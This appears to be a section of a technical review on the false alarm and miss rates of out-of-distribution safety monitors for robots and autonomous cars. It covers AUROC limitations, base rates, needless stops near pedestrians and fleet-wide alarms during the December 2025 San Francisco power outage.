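AUROC also equals the share of OOD cases that a monitor catches, averaged over every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. A robot can use only the lowest of these rates. False alarm rates below 1% contribute at most one percentage point to the AUROC, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch too few OOD cases at those rates to be useful.

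Suppose monitor A catches no dangers until its false alarm rate reaches 1%, and then catches all of them. Its AUROC is 99%. Monitor B catches 90% of dangers without any false alarms and does no better than chance on the rest, so its AUROC is 95%. Monitor B has a lower AUROC but is far better for a robot that must avoid false alarms.

Real scores are less extreme, but the problem remains. If the scores of normal and OOD cases each followed a Gaussian distribution with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 93% would catch only 41% of OOD cases at a 1% false alarm rate. The gradient score, with an AUROC of 71% on Shifts, would catch 6%.

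A single AUROC also combines results from every threshold, although a monitor can perform very differently from one threshold to another. The cost-ranking monitor of Farid and colleagues missed 7.9% of the harmful errors at one threshold and 28.8% at another. Choosing a threshold requires the false alarm rate and the miss rate at each one.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good pair of rates can produce mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Let $q$ be the share of cases that are dangerous, $f$ the false alarm rate and $m$ the miss rate. The share of alarms that are real is

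$$\frac{q\,(1-m)}{q\,(1-m)+(1-q)\,f}.$$

Farid and colleagues had 2,568 windows, of which 3.5%, or about 90, were dangerous. The monitor misses 7.9% of the dangerous windows and catches the other 83. It also flags 8.4% of the 2,478 harmless windows, which adds 208 false alarms. Only 83 of the 291 alarms, or about 28%, are correct.

Requiring several monitors to agree has limited benefit. Farid and colleagues also tested a combination that raised an alarm only if all four of its methods did. It reduced the false alarm rate to 1.5% but missed 61.6% of the dangerous windows, and by the same formula about half of its alarms would still be false.

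Harmful errors are probably much rarer on the street than in these simulated scenarios. If one window in 1,000 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, only about 1% of the alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 8.4% to 0.09%.

Many tests hide this problem because they contain a far higher share of abnormal cases than ordinary traffic does. De Vita and colleagues used 1,000 safe runs and 1,000 collisions in their simulator. In the simulated crossing, 230 of the 500 checks came after the pedestrian had started to charge, so 95% of the alarms were real. If the pedestrian were charging at only one check in 1,000, about 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

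### From checks to hours

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it raises about 360 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour requires a rate below 0.003%, and guaranteeing that limit with a conformal threshold would take at least 35,999 normal examples.

The number of false alarms grows if the monitor checks each agent separately. Scenes in the Shifts recordings contain 29 agents on average, so a 1% false alarm rate for each agent would give more than 10,000 false alarms an hour. False alarms tend to cluster, so there would be fewer interruptions than alarms. If each cluster lasted five checks, 360 false alarms would cause 72 interruptions.

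Clustering also means that readers can't simply convert a per-check rate to a per-trajectory rate. The Trajectron++ monitor's rate, for example, was about 4% per check but 14% per trajectory. If a paper reports only one of these rates, readers can't work out the others from it.

Farid and colleagues measured the alarm rate over time in one experiment. They gave a simulated car a ten-second plan and let it make a new one only when their monitor raised an alarm, which it did whenever the observed cost was in roughly the top quarter of the predicted costs. Over 651 scenarios, the average time between new plans ranged from 3.6 seconds when the car followed another vehicle to 5.2 seconds when it stopped at a traffic light, or roughly 700 to 1,000 alarms an hour. This rate is acceptable for replanning, which takes only some computation, but a car could not brake that often.

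### The cost of needless stops

If a car stopped for five seconds at each of 360 false alarms an hour, it would stand still for half of every hour. Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how much delay or danger it causes and on the share of alarms that are real. When 28% of alarms are real, there are about 2.5 false alarms for each real one, so responding is worthwhile if the benefit of preventing one danger outweighs the harm of 2.5 needless responses. When 1% are real, the benefit has to outweigh the harm of about 90. A slight slowdown easily meets that condition, but hard braking in front of another car may not.

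Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured needless stops by simulated robots near real pedestrians. They placed stationary robots, each with a radius of 0.3 m, on a grid over recordings of 898 pedestrians in three public places. A robot had to signal a stop whenever someone was closer than a set limit. Their stopping rules check distance and do not detect unfamiliar behaviour, but a robot loses the same time to a needless stop either way.

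One rule used only the sideways distance between robot and pedestrian as seen by the camera, ignoring depth. A sideways distance is never longer than the true distance, so with exact positions the rule can't miss a dangerous encounter. It caught all of the roughly 73,000 dangerous encounters, but it also stopped the robot for people far in front of it or far behind it.

The geometry predicts how often such a stop is justified. The rule reacts to anyone in a strip that runs the whole depth $D$ of the scene, but only people in a circle around the robot are too close. If $\tau$ is the distance limit, $R$ is the robot's radius and people are spread evenly, the justified share is the area of the circle divided by the area of the strip:

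$$\frac{\pi(\tau+R)^2}{2(\tau+R)\,D}=\frac{\pi(\tau+R)}{2D}.$$

With a limit of 0.5 m and a scene 17 m deep, this is about 7%. Across all scenes and limits, Taiwo and Ekechi found that 5.6% to 31.9% of the rule's stop decisions were justified, close to what the formula predicted. The robots stood still needlessly 22% to 52% of the time.

Taiwo and Ekechi then replaced the exact positions with estimates from camera images. The resulting miss rates varied widely with what was counted. In one scene with a 0.5 m limit, the sideways rule missed 39% of dangerous moments when each pair of pedestrian and robot was counted separately. It missed 28% of dangerous encounters from start to finish, and robots failed to stop in 13% of the moments when they should have. The last figure is lowest partly because a robot may stop for the wrong person while someone else is too close, which still counts as stopping.

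False alarms, by contrast, became more frequent. For a single pedestrian and robot, the rule wrongly reacted in 6% of harmless moments. But a robot stops if any pedestrian triggers the rule, so robots stood still needlessly 21% of the time.

A rule that used the estimated true distance reduced needless stopping to 1% of the time, but robots failed to stop in 41% of the moments when they should have. Adding a safety margin of two standard deviations of the position estimate raised needless stopping to 12% and reduced misses to 15%.

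Many of these misses happened because the software didn't detect the pedestrian. It found only 43% of the people in this scene, which the camera viewed from above. A robot's own cameras may do better. Most tests of OOD monitors use recorded trajectories that already contain each agent's position, so their miss rates don't count people a robot fails to detect.

### Alarms across a whole fleet

An average false alarm rate does not show how many robots will raise an alarm at the same time. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help 1% of the time. If the causes are independent, about 30 cars need help at any moment, with a standard deviation of about five, so 70 remote assistants are more than enough. But if a shared cause makes a tenth of the fleet raise an alarm at once, 300 cars need help.

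The San Francisco power failure of December 2025 had this effect on Waymo's requests for confirmation at dark traffic lights. Waymo had introduced the requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages. This outage affected up to 130,000 customers, and Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

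Answering the requests one at a time may not clear such a jam. Stanford CIS points out that some cars may have to move before others can, which is difficult to arrange if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

Waymo paused its service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Its later software update gives the cars information about regional outages, which can explain dark traffic lights. An operator could also use regional information to interpret alarms about unusual behaviour. When many cars in one area raise an alarm within minutes, a common cause is likely, and the operator could raise the alarm threshold for all of them. But this would make the cars miss more dangers while people are behaving unusually.

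### Misses on public roads

None of the rates in the table comes from a monitor operating on public roads. Waymo's account of the power failure is about traffic lights rather than behaviour, and it gives neither the number of requests nor a false alarm or miss rate. We can infer from the 7,000 dark junctions its cars crossed that most crossings succeeded, but not how many requests were unnecessary or whether a car went ahead when it should have asked.

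Misses are harder to count than false alarms because they leave no record unless something goes wrong. An operator can review every alarm, but to find misses, someone has to search the driving where the monitor raised no alarm. With one dangerous window in 1,000 and the error rates of Farid and colleagues, a reviewer would find one miss in about 11,600 windows without an alarm. Finding 30 misses, enough for a rough estimate of the rate, would take about 350,000 such windows.

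Farid and colleagues labelled 2,568 windows, but few were dangerous, so their miss rate of 7.9% is based on about seven missed windows. Their reported margin of 0.7 percentage points comes from repeated runs on the same windows. With so few dangerous windows, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 15%.
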